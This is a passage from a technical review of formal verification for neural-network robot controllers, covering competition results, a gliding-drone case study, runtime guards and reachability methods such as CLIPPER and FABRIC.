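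The developers also know the problems in advance and adjust their tools to each one. JuliaReach's developers set its error tolerance to 0.5 for docking and to one billionth for the pendulums, and they chose how to divide each starting set. An engineer with a new robot would have to find such settings without years of practice on the same problem. To address this, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues proposed in 2024 a test on unseen problems with no tuning allowed, but in 2026 the developers were still choosing settings for each problem.

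Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) goes further and argues that larger test problems would not be enough. A proof is about symbols, and it applies to a physical machine only as far as the model matches that machine. Models of the physical world are approximations, and nobody can fully measure the starting conditions of a real situation. Dickson therefore expects guarantees about rough approximations over short periods, but no strong guarantees about the world itself.

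That describes the existing proofs well, but it is less certain as a prediction. Engineers already build bridges and aircraft from approximate models by leaving a margin for error, and a proof can include a margin too. Whether the margin can be wide enough for a busy street without making the proof fail depends on the particular model, so a general argument cannot settle it.

### A new problem: the gliding drone

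Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2025) carried out something close to the proposed test in *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*. The existing tools and yearly competitions had given them the impression that verification would soon be effective in real applications. They then tried it on a machine that the tools' developers had not prepared for. Two of them had helped write the tutorial for Vehicle, one of the tools they used, so they were not novices.

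The drone is a glider a few centimetres across, modelled on the winged seed of the Javan cucumber, *Alsomitra macrocarpa*. The seed weighs about 500 times as much as a dandelion's but falls at a similar speed because it glides well. Swarms of these drones could carry weather or pollution sensors. They could also collide, drift into restricted airspace or land in a fragile habitat, so their designers want some assurance about where they go. The drone steers by shifting its centre of mass, which tips its nose up or down.

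Kessler and colleagues modelled the flight in two dimensions and still air. The state has six variables: two components of velocity, the rate of rotation, the pitch angle, and the horizontal and vertical positions x₅ and x₆. Although there are few variables, the equations contain far more nonlinear terms than those of any competition problem. Lift, drag and the point where they act depend on the angle at which the air meets the wing, and the model blends one set of formulas for small angles with another for large ones.

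The drone must follow the line x₆ = −x₅, a steady descent at 45 degrees. The researchers tuned a conventional controller by hand and ran nine simulations with it. They recorded 24 of its commands in each simulation and trained a network to imitate them. The network is tiny, with six inputs, one output and 11 neurons in its hidden layers, and it issues a command every half second.

Ideally, they would have proved that from any starting state, and at every time t after some settling time t*, the drone stays within a distance y* of the line:

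|x₆(t) + x₅(t)| ≤ y* for all t ≥ t*.

No tool they had could express this. CORA needs a finite time horizon, and Marabou, which verifies networks in isolation, can't handle the differential equations that describe the flight. They therefore split the task in two and gave something up in each half.

#### The network alone

For the first half, they ignored the flight model and asked whether the network always issues a sensible command. They wrote the requirements in Vehicle, a language that translates statements about physical quantities into queries for Marabou. One requirement was that the network pitches the drone down whenever the drone is at least y* above the line, and another was that it pitches the drone up whenever the drone is at least y* below. For each requirement, they looked for the smallest y* at which Marabou could verify it.

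The smallest values were 46 above the line and 42 below it. The drone's horizontal position in the training data runs only from about 0.5 to 42 in the same units, so the guarantee applies only once the drone is about as far off course as the whole flight is long. Kessler and colleagues call the resulting region "so wide as to be useless in real applications".

They tried to improve the network with adversarial training. At each training point, the algorithm searches nearby for the input that changes the output most, and penalises the network for how steeply the output changes. This lowered the first value from 46 to 30 and left the second at 42. Training the network directly on the logical requirements lowered the first value to 27 at best and also did not change the second.

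Other requirements were less informative. One required a moderate command when the drone was near the line at a moderate pitch, and it failed at every width tested. Another required a drone just above the line and diving fast to pull up, and it passed at every width for every network. The researchers also tried to verify that small changes to the inputs could not change the command by more than a set amount. With input changes of up to 0.001 and the strictest limit, they verified this at 17.0% of the training points for the ordinary network and 23.9% for the adversarially trained one. With larger changes, many of the ordinary network's queries timed out.

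#### The drone in flight

The other half was a true closed-loop proof in CORA, with a time limit of 20 seconds. The drone had to finish within a distance of 2 from the line. CORA could not run on the original equations because it uses formulas for their first and second derivatives at each step, and these became longer than MATLAB, the software it runs on, allows. The researchers simplified the equations by restricting the pitch angle and ignoring how the drone's rotation affects the angle of the oncoming air.

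The computed sets still grew out of control. To contain them, Kessler and colleagues divided the starting range into smaller pieces and advanced the model in 2,000 steps of a hundredth of a second each. Some computations took more than eight hours. Even so, only one of the six variables could start with a range of values. The initial height ranged from 1.43 to 4.29, and the other five variables were fixed. When the researchers widened a second variable, the sets grew out of control again.

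Within those limits, the proof succeeded for the adversarially trained network and failed for the ordinary one. This is the study's most encouraging result, and it matches the competition's finding that training can make a controller easier to verify. Kessler and colleagues caution that the two networks may also differ in how well they learned to fly the drone, which would explain part of the difference in results.

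Kessler and colleagues trace CORA's trouble with the glider mainly to the number of nonlinear terms in the equations. The size of the network can't explain the tools' difficulties, since 11 neurons is far fewer than they handle elsewhere. Nor can the number of state variables, since CORA verified the competition's quadrotor, which has twelve, in 33 seconds, with a range of starting values for six of them. The quadrotor problem lasts only 5 seconds, though, so the glider's longer flight may have made it harder. A tool's success on a system with twelve variables is therefore a poor guide to whether it will work on a new robot with six.

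Some of the obstacles were ordinary software problems. Marabou could not compare two outputs of the same network, so the researchers gave it a file containing the network twice. CORA could not rescale inputs, so they built the rescaling into the network as extra layers. The project also needed three programming languages. Developers can fix these problems, and Kessler and colleagues conclude that combining tools "holds promise" if they do. The exploding sets are more serious. The researchers suggest that CORA could approximate the derivatives numerically instead of deriving formulas for them, but they found that this is not straightforward for whole sets of states.

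For now, the study supports the sceptics. Experienced researchers modelled a simplified two-dimensional glider with no wind and used a very small network, and their proof covers only a single line of starting heights.

### Proving something other than the network

Both camps assume that the network must be verified. The third view is that safety requirements apply to the robot, so the network may compute a dangerous command as long as the robot never carries it out. A runtime guard can check every command and replace any that would take the robot to a state from which a simple backup controller could not keep it safe. If an engineer can prove that the guard and the backup work, the robot stays safe whatever the network does, and the network can be treated as a black box.

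Reachability tools compute sets that are too large when they treat the controller as an adversary. With a guard, that assumption is reasonable, because the engineer makes it deliberately and designs the guard to cope with it. The network can then be any size, and its developers can retrain it every week without repeating the proof, as long as the guard, the backup and the machine stay the same.

The guard has to be proved, however, not merely plausible. Song and colleagues tested controllers that switch between a learned and a conventional component, and concluded that such combinations are promising and that falling back on a conventional controller can be safer in complex scenarios. In their chemical reactor tests, however, four search algorithms made 120 attempts in all to find a safety violation for each controller. They succeeded 118 times against the conventional controller, never against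 any of the three learned ones, and 25 times against a combined controller that switched according to the situation. The researchers had designed the switching rules by judgement, and the combination was less safe here than the network by itself.

The argument from operating statistics does not rely on a model. A closed-loop proof covers only what its model includes, and the model may omit worn brakes, glare on a lens or a child behind a parked van. A fleet on real streets encounters all of these as often as they normally occur, and its crash rate reflects them even if no one has modeled them. The record also measures how often people are hurt, which regulators and the public care about. On this view, Waymo's hundreds of millions of miles are better evidence than any proof about a two-variable model of a car.

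The weakness of operating records as evidence is that they take time to build. A company can't have a long driverless record before its first driverless trip, and a manufacturer with twenty delivery robots may never have one. Even a mature fleet needs other evidence for each new release. A proof, even a narrow one, is available before deployment.

### What evidence would change minds

The disagreement is partly about how much certainty a safety argument needs. This became apparent in the 2024 competition, where a tool called GoTube was the only one to verify the cart and pole. GoTube encloses simulated runs in a tube that contains all possible runs with a chosen confidence, which was 90% in the competition. It does not carry errors forward from one step to the next, so it can handle problems on which other tools' sets grow too large to be useful. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues called its results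 impressive but doubted that a comparison with full proofs was fair. Someone who accepts a crash rate with a 95% confidence interval has little reason to reject a probabilistic result like GoTube's in principle, though its 90% refers to a model and the crash rate to actual roads. But a one-in-ten chance that the tube is wrong will not satisfy people who want a proof because rare failures matter most.

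Solving larger problems on paper would do little to persuade those who share Dickson's doubts. They would need evidence that real machines behave as the models predict. Reachability analysis makes this easy to test, because it gives the region where the machine should be at each moment of a run. A team could compute these regions for a drone, fly it many times from the permitted starting states, and record whether it ever left them. One excursion would show that the model was wrong or its margins too small. Thousands of flights without one, in ordinary weather, would be good evidence that the proof holds for the drone as well as for the equations. Optimists should welcome the same experiment, since they claim that the robots themselves are safe.

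The choice between the optimists' view and that of the supporters of guards depends mainly on what information a guard needs. A guard that keeps a drone above a minimum height can use an altimeter. One that keeps a car from hitting pedestrians needs their locations, as Waymo's validation layer does, and getting them from a learned perception system would make the safety argument depend on an unproved network again. Supporters could answer with a guard that uses simple, independent sensors and intervenes rarely enough for the robot to remain useful. But such a guard would still struggle to enforce rules such as stopping for a school bus, because it would have to recognise the bus. The more requirements of that kind a robot has, the stronger the case for verifying the networks themselves.

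The dispute over toy problems should be the easiest to settle. Song and colleagues' nine systems are public, and a closed-loop proof for a learned controller on several of them would answer the complaint about industrial relevance. Another test would be to verify the glider over a range of starting values in all six variables, with some wind. To persuade a sceptic, the developers would have to succeed without months of tuning. If they kept failing for several years, despite faster computers and better-trained controllers, optimists would have to explain why the early progress had not carried over. Sasaki and colleagues themselves call for harder problems, with larger networks, richer plant dynamics or more demanding requirements, but the competition has used the same twelve problems for three years.

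## State dimension and controller size

The competition's twelve problems are also a good record of the plant and network sizes that closed-loop proofs can handle. The plants have at most twelve state variables, and the controllers take at most twelve inputs. The largest number of outputs is nine, in the aircraft collision-avoidance problem, where the network scores each advisory the pilot might receive. The networks have at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, and Sasaki and colleagues call them "fairly simple".

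### The 2026 results by problem

In the table, a plain number is the time in seconds a tool took to prove the requirement, "false" means the tool falsified it, and a dash means the tool's developers reported no result.

| Problem | State variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 2 | 4.1 | 0.6 | 4.1 | False |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 3, plus the current advisory | 3 cases proved, 5 false | 3 cases proved, 5 false | 2 cases proved, 2 false | – |
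| Double pendulum, wider limits | 4 | Unknown | 67 | 825 | – |
| Double pendulum, narrower limits | 4 | False | False | False | – |
| Cart on a spring, staying within limits | 4 | 9.0 | 2.9 | 66 | – |
| Cart on a spring, reaching a goal (two controllers) | 4 | 4.7 and 2.4 | 7.1 and 5.9 | 0.15 and 0.12 | 0.04 and 0.04 |
| Unicycle model of a car | 4 | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 | – |
| Navigation, ordinary training | 4 | 412 | 135 | Unknown | – |
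| Navigation, set-based training | 4 | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 | 33 |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | Unknown | – | Unknown | – |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 227, for 2.6% of the starting set | Unknown | – | – |
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 | Unclear |
| Airplane | 12 | False | False | False | – |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 33 | 3,466 | Unknown | – |

Two plants, the quadrotor and the airplane, have twelve state variables, but only the quadrotor meets its requirement. A single flight that violates the airplane's requirement is enough to disprove it. JuliaReach's developers found one by starting every variable at its highest permitted value, and the aircraft strayed too far sideways within seven control steps. Extra variables add little computation to such a check, because the tool follows one trajectory instead of a whole set of them.

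The next largest proofs have six variables, and both are easier than that number suggests. In the cruise-control problem, three of the six describe the car ahead, whose braking the problem prescribes. In attitude control, which concerns the rotation of a rigid body, every variable starts within a range only 0.01 wide. (Sasaki and colleagues list immrax's result on this problem as false in their table, but write in the text that the tool verified it.)

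As with the glider, the number of variables does not explain the difficulty of the two problems that remain open over their full starting sets, since each has only four. The docking spacecraft moves according to linear equations, but its speed limit rises with its distance from the target, which gives the unsafe set a curved boundary. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the tools' failure to this nonlinear requirement. For the cart and pole, they suspect the cause is the controller's rate of 50 commands a second.

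### A quadrotor that starts level

The quadrotor resembles a commercial machine more closely than most of the other problems do. Its 12 state variables are three position coordinates, three velocities, three angles (roll, pitch and yaw) and three rotation rates. A network with three hidden layers of 64 neurons each sets the thrust and the roll and pitch torques ten times a second. Within a five-second horizon, the drone must rise to an altitude between 0.94 and 1.06 metres and hold it.

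CORA proved this in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach took 3,466 seconds, after its developers cut the starting set into 1,024 pieces, using eight ranges for each position coordinate and two for the forward velocity. JuliaReach could not prove the requirement until its developers shrank the starting range of each position and velocity from ±0.4 to ±0.004. Making all six ranges a hundred times narrower left 10⁻¹² of the original volume. The proof for this smaller set took about 10 seconds. At that rate, covering the original set with boxes of the same size would take about 300,000 years. Larger boxes might have worked, but Sasaki and colleagues do not report any.

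Even the full starting set varies only the positions and velocities among the twelve state variables. The angles and rotation rates all start at zero, so the drone begins level and not rotating. A real drone tilts when it accelerates or meets a gust, and the proof does not cover flights that begin with the drone tilted. The yaw rate also stays at zero throughout, because the model sets the yaw torque to zero and gives the drone equal moments of inertia about its roll and pitch axes. The requirement concerns only altitude, so drifting sideways would not violate it.

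A tool that relies on splitting would need much more computation to cover a wider starting set. If CROWN-Reach also had to cover ranges of angles and rotation rates, halving each of those six ranges would multiply the number of pieces by 64, to 65,536. At the same speed, the proof would take about two and a half days, provided the halves were narrow enough for it to succeed.

### Why cost rises with dimension

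Splitting the set of states takes computation that grows exponentially with the state dimension. A tool can avoid splitting if its bounds are tight enough on the whole set, but approximation errors build up through the plant dynamics as well as through the network.

Suppose the state has two variables, the set of possible states is a square with an area of 1, and the plant rotates this square by 45 degrees at every step. After the first step, the smallest upright box that contains the rotated square has an area of 2. After the second step, the true set is an upright square again, still with an area of 1. But the tool rotates the box from the previous step instead of the true set, so the new enclosure has an area of 4. The enclosure's area doubles at every step, and after ten steps it is 1,024 times the area of the true set.

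CORA avoids this loss by using zonotopes, which are sets defined by a centre and a list of directions in which the state may vary. The tool can rotate a zonotope exactly by rotating its directions. CORA's version, the polynomial zonotope, can also represent curved sets, and the tool uses it for both the network and the plant. CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach represent the network and the plant differently, and must combine the two representations as the loop runs. This difference may explain much of the gap between the tools on the quadrotor, though Sasaki and colleagues do not test this.

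Nonlinear equations of motion add to the computation. JuliaReach and CROWN-Reach enclose the motion in Taylor models, which are polynomials with an error range. A general polynomial of degree three has 10 coefficients in two variables and 455 in twelve. JuliaReach's developers kept the quadrotor's polynomials linear in the state, which requires only 13 coefficients, but the error range then has to cover all the nonlinear dependence on the state.

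Sasaki and colleagues note that verifying a neural network is an NP-complete problem. No known algorithm solves such problems quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. In a ReLU network, the difficulty comes from the number of possible combinations of units that are on (passing their input through) and off (returning zero). For any one combination, the whole network is a linear function and easy to check, but a starting set that leaves k units undecided allows up to 2ᵏ combinations.

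The competition's problems are far from that worst case. The controller for the unicycle model has 500 ReLU units, which could in principle produce 2⁵⁰⁰ combinations. Akinwande and colleagues found only seven undecided units in a first pass over this problem, which allow at most 128 combinations.

### CLIPPER: treating the plant like a network

Akinwande and colleagues used CLIPPER, a tool that applies the methods of network verifiers to closed loops. Network verifiers can handle large networks partly because bound propagation runs quickly on graphics processors. But bound propagation normally works with a fixed list of simple operations, and a robot's equations contain terms that combine several variables, such as speed multiplied by the cosine of the heading. CLIPPER bounds each such term as a whole, in a form that bound propagation can use.

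CLIPPER first lays a grid over the range of states. It calculates a lower and an upper value of the term at each grid point and joins these values into two surfaces made of flat pieces, with the term between them. It then replaces the lower surface with a single plane beneath it and the upper surface with a single plane above it. The planes are valid bounds at any slope, because CLIPPER shifts each one up or down until it clears the surface at every grid point. It can therefore adjust the slopes to tighten the bounds.

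For the term x², with x between −1 and 1 and grid points at −1, 0 and 1, the upper surface joins the values 1, 0 and 1 with straight lines. These lines rise above the curve by at most 0.25, so the same shape moved down by 0.25 serves as the lower surface. Horizontal lines at −0.25 and 1 enclose both surfaces, with a gap of 1.25. If the tool splits the range at zero, the lines x − 0.25 and x enclose the term on the right-hand half, with a gap of only 0.25.

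The planes have the same mathematical form as the bounds on a network's units, so CLIPPER can put the plant and the network into one calculation. It links copies of the plant and network for successive control steps and carries linear bounds through the chain. This preserves each command's dependence on the state that produced it, as in the hand-worked example with u = −x.

If the bounds are still too loose, CLIPPER splits the problem in two and tries each half separately. It can divide the range of a state variable, at the start or at a later step, or it can divide a neuron's input range so that a ReLU unit is on in one half and off in the other. It splits the range that it estimates has the greatest effect on the final bound, and repeats this until it has verified every piece or found a counterexample.

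Ordinary network verifiers have no equivalent of splitting a state at a later step. Akinwande and colleagues measured the benefit of these later splits by letting the tool create 96 pieces and comparing the final sets with those from splitting only the starting range. Splitting at later steps gave a final set 1.4 times smaller on the unicycle and 1.7 times smaller on attitude control, and took 15 to 25 per cent longer.

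CLIPPER never split a neuron on any of the competition's problems. The networks are small, and most of the looseness in the bounds came from the plant dynamics. For robots like these, tighter bounds on the equations of motion would probably help more than a better network verifier.

Akinwande and colleagues report that CLIPPER solves 10 of 12 instances, which they adapted from nine of the competition's systems. Four of those ten have false requirements, and "solving" them means only computing the reachable sets. CLIPPER proved six of the eight requirements that the researchers believe to be true, and CORA, the strongest competing tool, proved five. On the unicycle, CORA took 13 seconds and CLIPPER took 79. Two older tools, which translate the whole loop into an optimisation problem with yes-or-no variables, took 3,941 and 16,348 seconds. CLIPPER reports each set as an axis-aligned box, and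 Akinwande and colleagues think this is why it does worse than CORA on robots that turn.

No tool in this comparison verified the quadrotor. CLIPPER, CORA, CROWN-Reach and immrax returned inconclusive results, and the two older tools do not accept the quadrotor's network because it uses smooth sigmoid units instead of ReLUs.

### Discrete time is a different problem

CORA's failure here does not contradict its 33-second proof in the competition, because the two results concern different mathematical systems. The competition's quadrotor moves continuously between commands. Akinwande and colleagues replaced continuous motion with forward Euler steps, which calculate the rate of change at the start of each interval and hold it constant until the end:

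x(t + δ) = x(t) + δ × (rate of change at time t).

The cart on a spring shows how much this can matter. Apart from a small extra term, its position p and velocity v obey p′ = v and v′ = −p. In continuous motion, p² + v² stays constant, so the cart swings back and forth by the same amount. With a half-second Euler step, the new value is

(p + 0.5v)² + (v − 0.5p)² = 1.25(p² + v²).

Each step therefore adds energy the real spring does not supply, and after ten steps the swing is about three times too large. Akinwande and colleagues list both of the cart's goal requirements as false in discrete time, although both hold in continuous time.

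The count of six proofs is uncertain because of the third cart problem. Its controller acts once a second, and the cart must stay within 2 units of its resting position. With the equations and one-second step that Akinwande and colleagues give, the cart would pass that limit at the third step from every permitted start, whatever the controller did. They still report a proof, so they may have calculated with a shorter step than the one they describe.

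CROWN-Reach had no discrete-time mode, so Akinwande and colleagues modified its source code for the comparison. The modified version failed on cruise control, which the original proves in three seconds. CROWN-Reach's low score in discrete time may therefore be due as much to the conversion as to the method.

A continuous-time proof has to cover the moments between commands, which a discrete-time proof doesn't cover. A discrete-time proof can also fail to hold for a real machine because Euler steps only approximate its motion. To apply such a proof to a drone, an engineer would have to bound the difference between the discrete model and the drone's continuous motion.

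### Training a controller for an easier proof

Developers can also make a proof easier by training the controller differently, as CORA's results on the competition's navigation problem showed. The robot's two controllers each have two hidden layers of 64 neurons, but one was trained in the ordinary way and the other with set-based training. Set-based training uses whole sets of states and favours a network whose commands vary little between neighbouring states, so the reachable sets grow more slowly. Results from the other tools indicate how much the benefit depends on the verification method.

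| Tool and model of time | Ordinary training | Set-based training |
|---|---|---|
| CORA, continuous | 412 s | 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach, continuous | 135 s, 640 pieces | 22 s, 25 pieces |
| JuliaReach, continuous | Not proved | 7.6 s |
| immrax, continuous | No result | 33 s, 225 pieces |
| CORA, discrete | 265 s | 7.4 s |
| CLIPPER, discrete | 865 s | 106 s |

Every tool that verified both controllers was faster on the one with set-based training, but the speedup ranged from sixfold for CROWN-Reach to about 180-fold for CORA. CORA's developers helped invent the training method, so the resulting network may suit their tool particularly well. But the method also helped JuliaReach, a different group's tool, which could verify only the controller trained this way.

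If a 180-fold saving carried over to a larger robot, it would offset the added computation from halving the ranges of seven more variables. The robot in this problem has only four variables, so we can't tell from it whether the saving would carry over. Sasaki and colleagues also do not report how well each controller drives. A network that reacts less sharply to changes in its input is easier to bound, but a drone recovering from a gust may need a sharp reaction.

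### Certificates and the size of what they cover

The number of variables matters for certificates too, because a tool has to check their conditions over a whole region of states.

*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) trains a controller and a Lyapunov function together, both designed to be easy to verify. It uses Lipschitz networks, whose output can change by no more than a fixed multiple of the change in the input. For a smooth network, this limit also gives bounds on the second and third derivatives, which the verifier can use to approximate the function closely over larger regions.

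The benefit of a higher-order error bound grows with the number of state variables. Suppose a check tolerates an error of 0.001. If the error equals the width of a piece, each variable needs 1,000 ranges, and four variables need 10¹² pieces. If the error equals the cube of the width, as it can with a bound on the third derivative, each variable needs 10 ranges, and four variables need 10,000 pieces. Real errors also depend on other constants, but this difference in scaling is why Wei and colleagues accept networks that can represent fewer functions.

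The study applied the method to six systems, including a cart and pole, a quadrotor that flies in a vertical plane, and a SCARA arm (a type of factory robot that moves mainly in the horizontal plane). Engineers usually describe a planar quadrotor with six variables, half the number for the full machine. Unlike many earlier studies, this one allows for disturbances, so the function has to decrease under every permitted disturbance.

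Barrier functions need a similar check. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, consider plants of the form x′ = f(x) + g(x)u, where the command u has fixed limits. The barrier function B is a neural network. It must be negative in all unsafe states, and wherever it is not negative it must satisfy

∇B(x)·f(x) + max over u of [∇B(x)·g(x)u] + αB(x) ≥ 0.

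Here ∇B is the gradient of B, α is a positive constant, and the first two terms together give the fastest rise in B that any permitted command can achieve. The inequality guarantees that a safe command always exists, but not that a particular learned controller will output one.

The awkward part is the gradient, which is a product of terms from each layer of the network and which the formula then multiplies by the equations of motion. Vertovec and colleagues replace every product with linear bounds. If a is at least a₀ and b is at least b₀, then (a − a₀)(b − b₀) cannot be negative, and rearranging gives

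ab ≥ a₀b + ab₀ − a₀b₀.

The right-hand side is linear in a and b, so bound propagation can continue. The tool divides the state space into simplices, which are triangles in two dimensions and their equivalents in higher ones. When the bounds on a simplex are inconclusive, the tool cuts it across its longest edge and computes bounds on the pieces.

The method verified all six barrier functions that the researchers tested. Two of them, each with 128 neurons, took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds. dReal, an established solver that works with the exact formulas, took 635 and 1,820 seconds on the same two networks and timed out on two others. As with CLIPPER, network size does not explain which problems were hard. The largest network, with 512 neurons, took 145 seconds and 9,142 regions, while the slowest check took 2,147 seconds and just over three million regions for a network of only 128 neurons.

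These times come from a desktop computer with a graphics card released in 2016. Current hardware would shorten them considerably, but it would not greatly increase the number of variables that can be handled, for the same reason that a threefold speed-up does little for a tool that splits.

### Platoons and other repeated structures

A system with many variables can still be manageable if it consists of copies of one part. For example, a platoon of ten vehicles, each following the one ahead, has 30 variables if each vehicle has three, as in the cruise-control problem. An engineer can avoid verifying all 30 together by proving, for a pair of neighbours, that if the vehicle ahead keeps its speed and braking within certain limits, the follower keeps a safe distance and stays within the same limits.

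If the leader obeys the limits, the statement applies to the second vehicle, then to the third, and so on. One proof with six variables therefore covers a platoon of any length, provided every vehicle has the same dynamics and controller, responds only to the vehicle ahead, and starts at a distance and speed the proof allows.

How hard the follower brakes matters as much as the distance. If each vehicle in a platoon of ten braked 10 per cent harder than the one ahead, the last would have to brake 2.4 times as hard as the leader, and at least one vehicle in the platoon would exceed the limits. If each braked 5 per cent less hard than the one ahead, the last would need only 63 per cent of the leader's braking.

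The competition's cruise-control proof cannot yet be used in such a chain. It covers only one braking command by the car ahead, and it proves that the follower keeps a safe distance without limiting how hard the follower brakes. A tool would have to account for every permitted pattern of braking by the car ahead and bound the follower's response to each. Verifying the pair this way would be harder, but the difficulty would not increase with the length of the platoon.

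City traffic has less of this structure because road users differ, they respond to several neighbours at once, and people control most of the vehicles. The parts of a walking robot are also hard to treat separately, because a push from one leg moves the body and all the other legs.

### The distance to a walking robot or a car in traffic

The state of a four-legged robot's body has twelve variables, the same number as the quadrotor's. If each leg has three joints, the joints add twelve angles and twelve rates, for a total of 36. The equations of motion also change whenever a foot touches or leaves the ground, and there are 16 possible combinations of feet on and off the ground. None of the competition's problems includes this kind of contact.

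Halving the range of each of the walking robot's 36 variables gives about 69 billion pieces. At CROWN-Reach's speed on the quadrotor, processing them would take more than 7,000 years on the competition's server, and each piece would probably take longer than one of the quadrotor's. The positions, speeds and headings of 30 other road users around a car make up 120 variables, and no conceivable increase in computing power would make uniform splitting practical for that many. A proof for either machine would need bounds tight enough to require little splitting, or a way to divide the problem into parts that can be treated separately.

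CORA's quadrotor result gives some reason to think that tighter bounds could work. Many operations on polynomial zonotopes run in polynomial time, so each added variable need not multiply the computing time. But we can't tell how computing time grows with the number of variables from one proof with twelve variables, six of which start at fixed values. A useful next step would be to let the same drone start at any tilt up to, say, ten degrees, with some rotation about each axis, and to require it to hold its horizontal position as well as its altitude.

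Tests on a series of robot arms would show more directly how verification time grows with the number of variables, because each extra joint adds one angle and one rate while the rest of the problem stays similar. Researchers could train controllers for arms with three, six, nine and twelve joints, give every variable a realistic starting range, and run the verification tools with fixed settings. If the time rose roughly with the square or cube of the number of variables, verifying a walking robot with 36 variables would be plausible, though the tools would still need a way to handle changing foot contacts. If the time doubled with every added variable, going from 12 to 36 would multiply it by about 17 million, and CORA's 33 seconds would become roughly 18 years.

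## Time horizon

CORA's computation for the quadrotor took 33 seconds and covers five seconds of flight. Delivery drones fly for many minutes and robotaxis drive for hours, so a proof about either would have to cover a much longer period or hold for a trip of any length.

### Seconds and control steps

A horizon in seconds measures how much of a trip a proof covers. The number of control steps, meaning how many times the network's commands feed back into the motion, matters more for verification tools. The competition's 2026 problems vary widely in both.

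| Problem | Horizon | Time between commands | Control steps | Best result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 1 s | 0.05 s | 20 | Proved |
| Quadrotor | 5 s | 0.1 s | 50 | Proved |
| Unicycle model of a car | 10 s | 0.2 s | 50 | Proved |
| Cart on a spring, staying within limits | 20 s | 1 s | 20 | Proved |
| Cart and pole | 10 s | 0.02 s | 500 | Proved for 2.6% of the starting set |
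| Spacecraft docking | 40 s | 1 s | 40 | Proved only for a smaller starting set |

No tool in the competition has proved a requirement over a full starting set for more than 20 seconds or 50 control steps. A controller that issues 20 commands a second issues 72,000 in an hour.

A proof covering an hour of operation is difficult because the computed sets tend to grow from step to step. Computing time alone would not rule it out. CORA took 227 seconds for the 500 steps of the cart and pole, and at that rate 72,000 steps, or one hour of operation, would take about nine hours.

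### How the computed set outgrows the true one

In the rotating-square example, each step turns the square by 45 degrees, and each new box is √2 times as wide as the last. After eight steps the square has made a full turn, but the box is (√2)⁸ = 16 times as wide as it was at the start. Researchers call this growth the wrapping effect.

More frequent commands can make the box widen more. A turn of θ degrees widens it by a factor of cos θ + sin θ. If the loop makes the same full turn in 80 steps of 4.5 degrees, each box is 7.5% wider than the one before, and the last is about 335 times as wide as the first. This is consistent with what Sasaki and colleagues suspect, that the cart and pole is hard because its controller acts 50 times a second.

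The effect can also make a stable robot look unstable. Suppose each step turns the square by 45 degrees and shrinks it to 0.8 of its width. After 40 steps, the true square is about 7,500 times narrower than at the start, while the box is 139 times wider. The box shrinks only if every step shrinks the square to less than 1/√2 (about 0.71) of its width.

Something similar seems to happen in the docking problem. The curved speed limit cannot be the only cause of the tools' failure, because CORA's set of possible positions also spreads out of control, and the speed limit plays no part in computing that set. A spacecraft coasting at 0.28 metres per second, the highest starting speed along one axis, would move only about 11 metres in 40 seconds.

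*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* measured the effect on a simulated rover.

A 2025 study compared NNV, which propagates sets of possible states step by step, with a method that calculates the worst outcome from every point on a fixed grid and so avoids having to enclose a moving set. NNV's sets were 1.9 to 3.2 times as conservative, and the ratio grew as errors accumulated. However, the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. At the 100 points per variable used for the rover, a quadrotor with 12 state variables would need 10²⁴ points.

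Shapes more flexible than boxes, such as zonotopes, can also fail. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026) followed trained networks for up to 40 steps, during which the sampled states contracted by more than four orders of magnitude. The study still had to allow for zonotope calculations that failed or returned non-finite values, and it counted those sets as infinite in size.

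### Fewer boxes and shorter chains

Symbolic reachability reduces the growth of the bounds by bounding several steps together. For example, an upright square turned 45 degrees needs a larger upright box to contain it, but a second 45-degree turn makes it upright again, so a tool that treats both turns as one step loses no precision. The method helps less on real robots, because the linear bounds on their nonlinear terms loosen as the steps accumulate. Bounding more steps together also makes the calculation larger. In CLIPPER, Akinwande and colleagues give every step its own disturbance, so a robot with four state variables and a 50-step horizon can have 204 uncertain inputs.

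Splitting the starting set helps for a while. In the rotating-square example, cutting each side into 16 gives 256 pieces. After a full turn, the box around each piece is as wide as the original square, and together the boxes span just under twice the true width. Keeping that precision through a second turn takes 65,536 pieces, and each further turn multiplies the number by 256.

*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) shortens the chain of forward steps by computing the last few backward. To show that a robot avoids an unsafe set, its tool computes forward from the starting set and backward from the unsafe set. The backward set contains every state that could lead to the unsafe set in the remaining steps. The robot is safe if no forward set overlaps the unsafe set and the last forward set does not overlap the backward set. To show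 that the robot reaches a goal, the backward set may contain only states that are certain to reach it, and the last forward set must lie entirely inside the backward set.

Working backward is harder because a network gives the command for a state, not the states that lead to a command. The tool first assumes the previous state could be anywhere in the robot's operating region and computes a box around the states that could have led to the target. It then repeats the calculation with this box instead of the whole region. On attitude control, repeating it made the box about 200 times smaller by volume.

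The researchers tested FABRIC on three of the competition's systems in discrete time, each with a small, a medium and a large controller. The ranges below cover all three sizes.

| Problem | Steps forward and backward | Forward analysis only | FABRIC, avoiding the unsafe set | FABRIC, reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart on a spring | 15 and 5 | 2.0–3.3 s | 6.4–8.9 s | 10–17 s |
| Unicycle | 47 and 3 | 1,158–2,928 s | 260–409 s | 261–385 s |
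| Attitude control | 8 and 2 | 5,823–7,223 s | 3,459–4,182 s | 7,350–10,659 s |

One forward run checks both parts of a requirement, whereas FABRIC needs a run for each. FABRIC's two runs together were still 2.2 to 3.7 times as fast as the forward run on the unicycle, but they took about twice as long on attitude control and several times as long on the cart.

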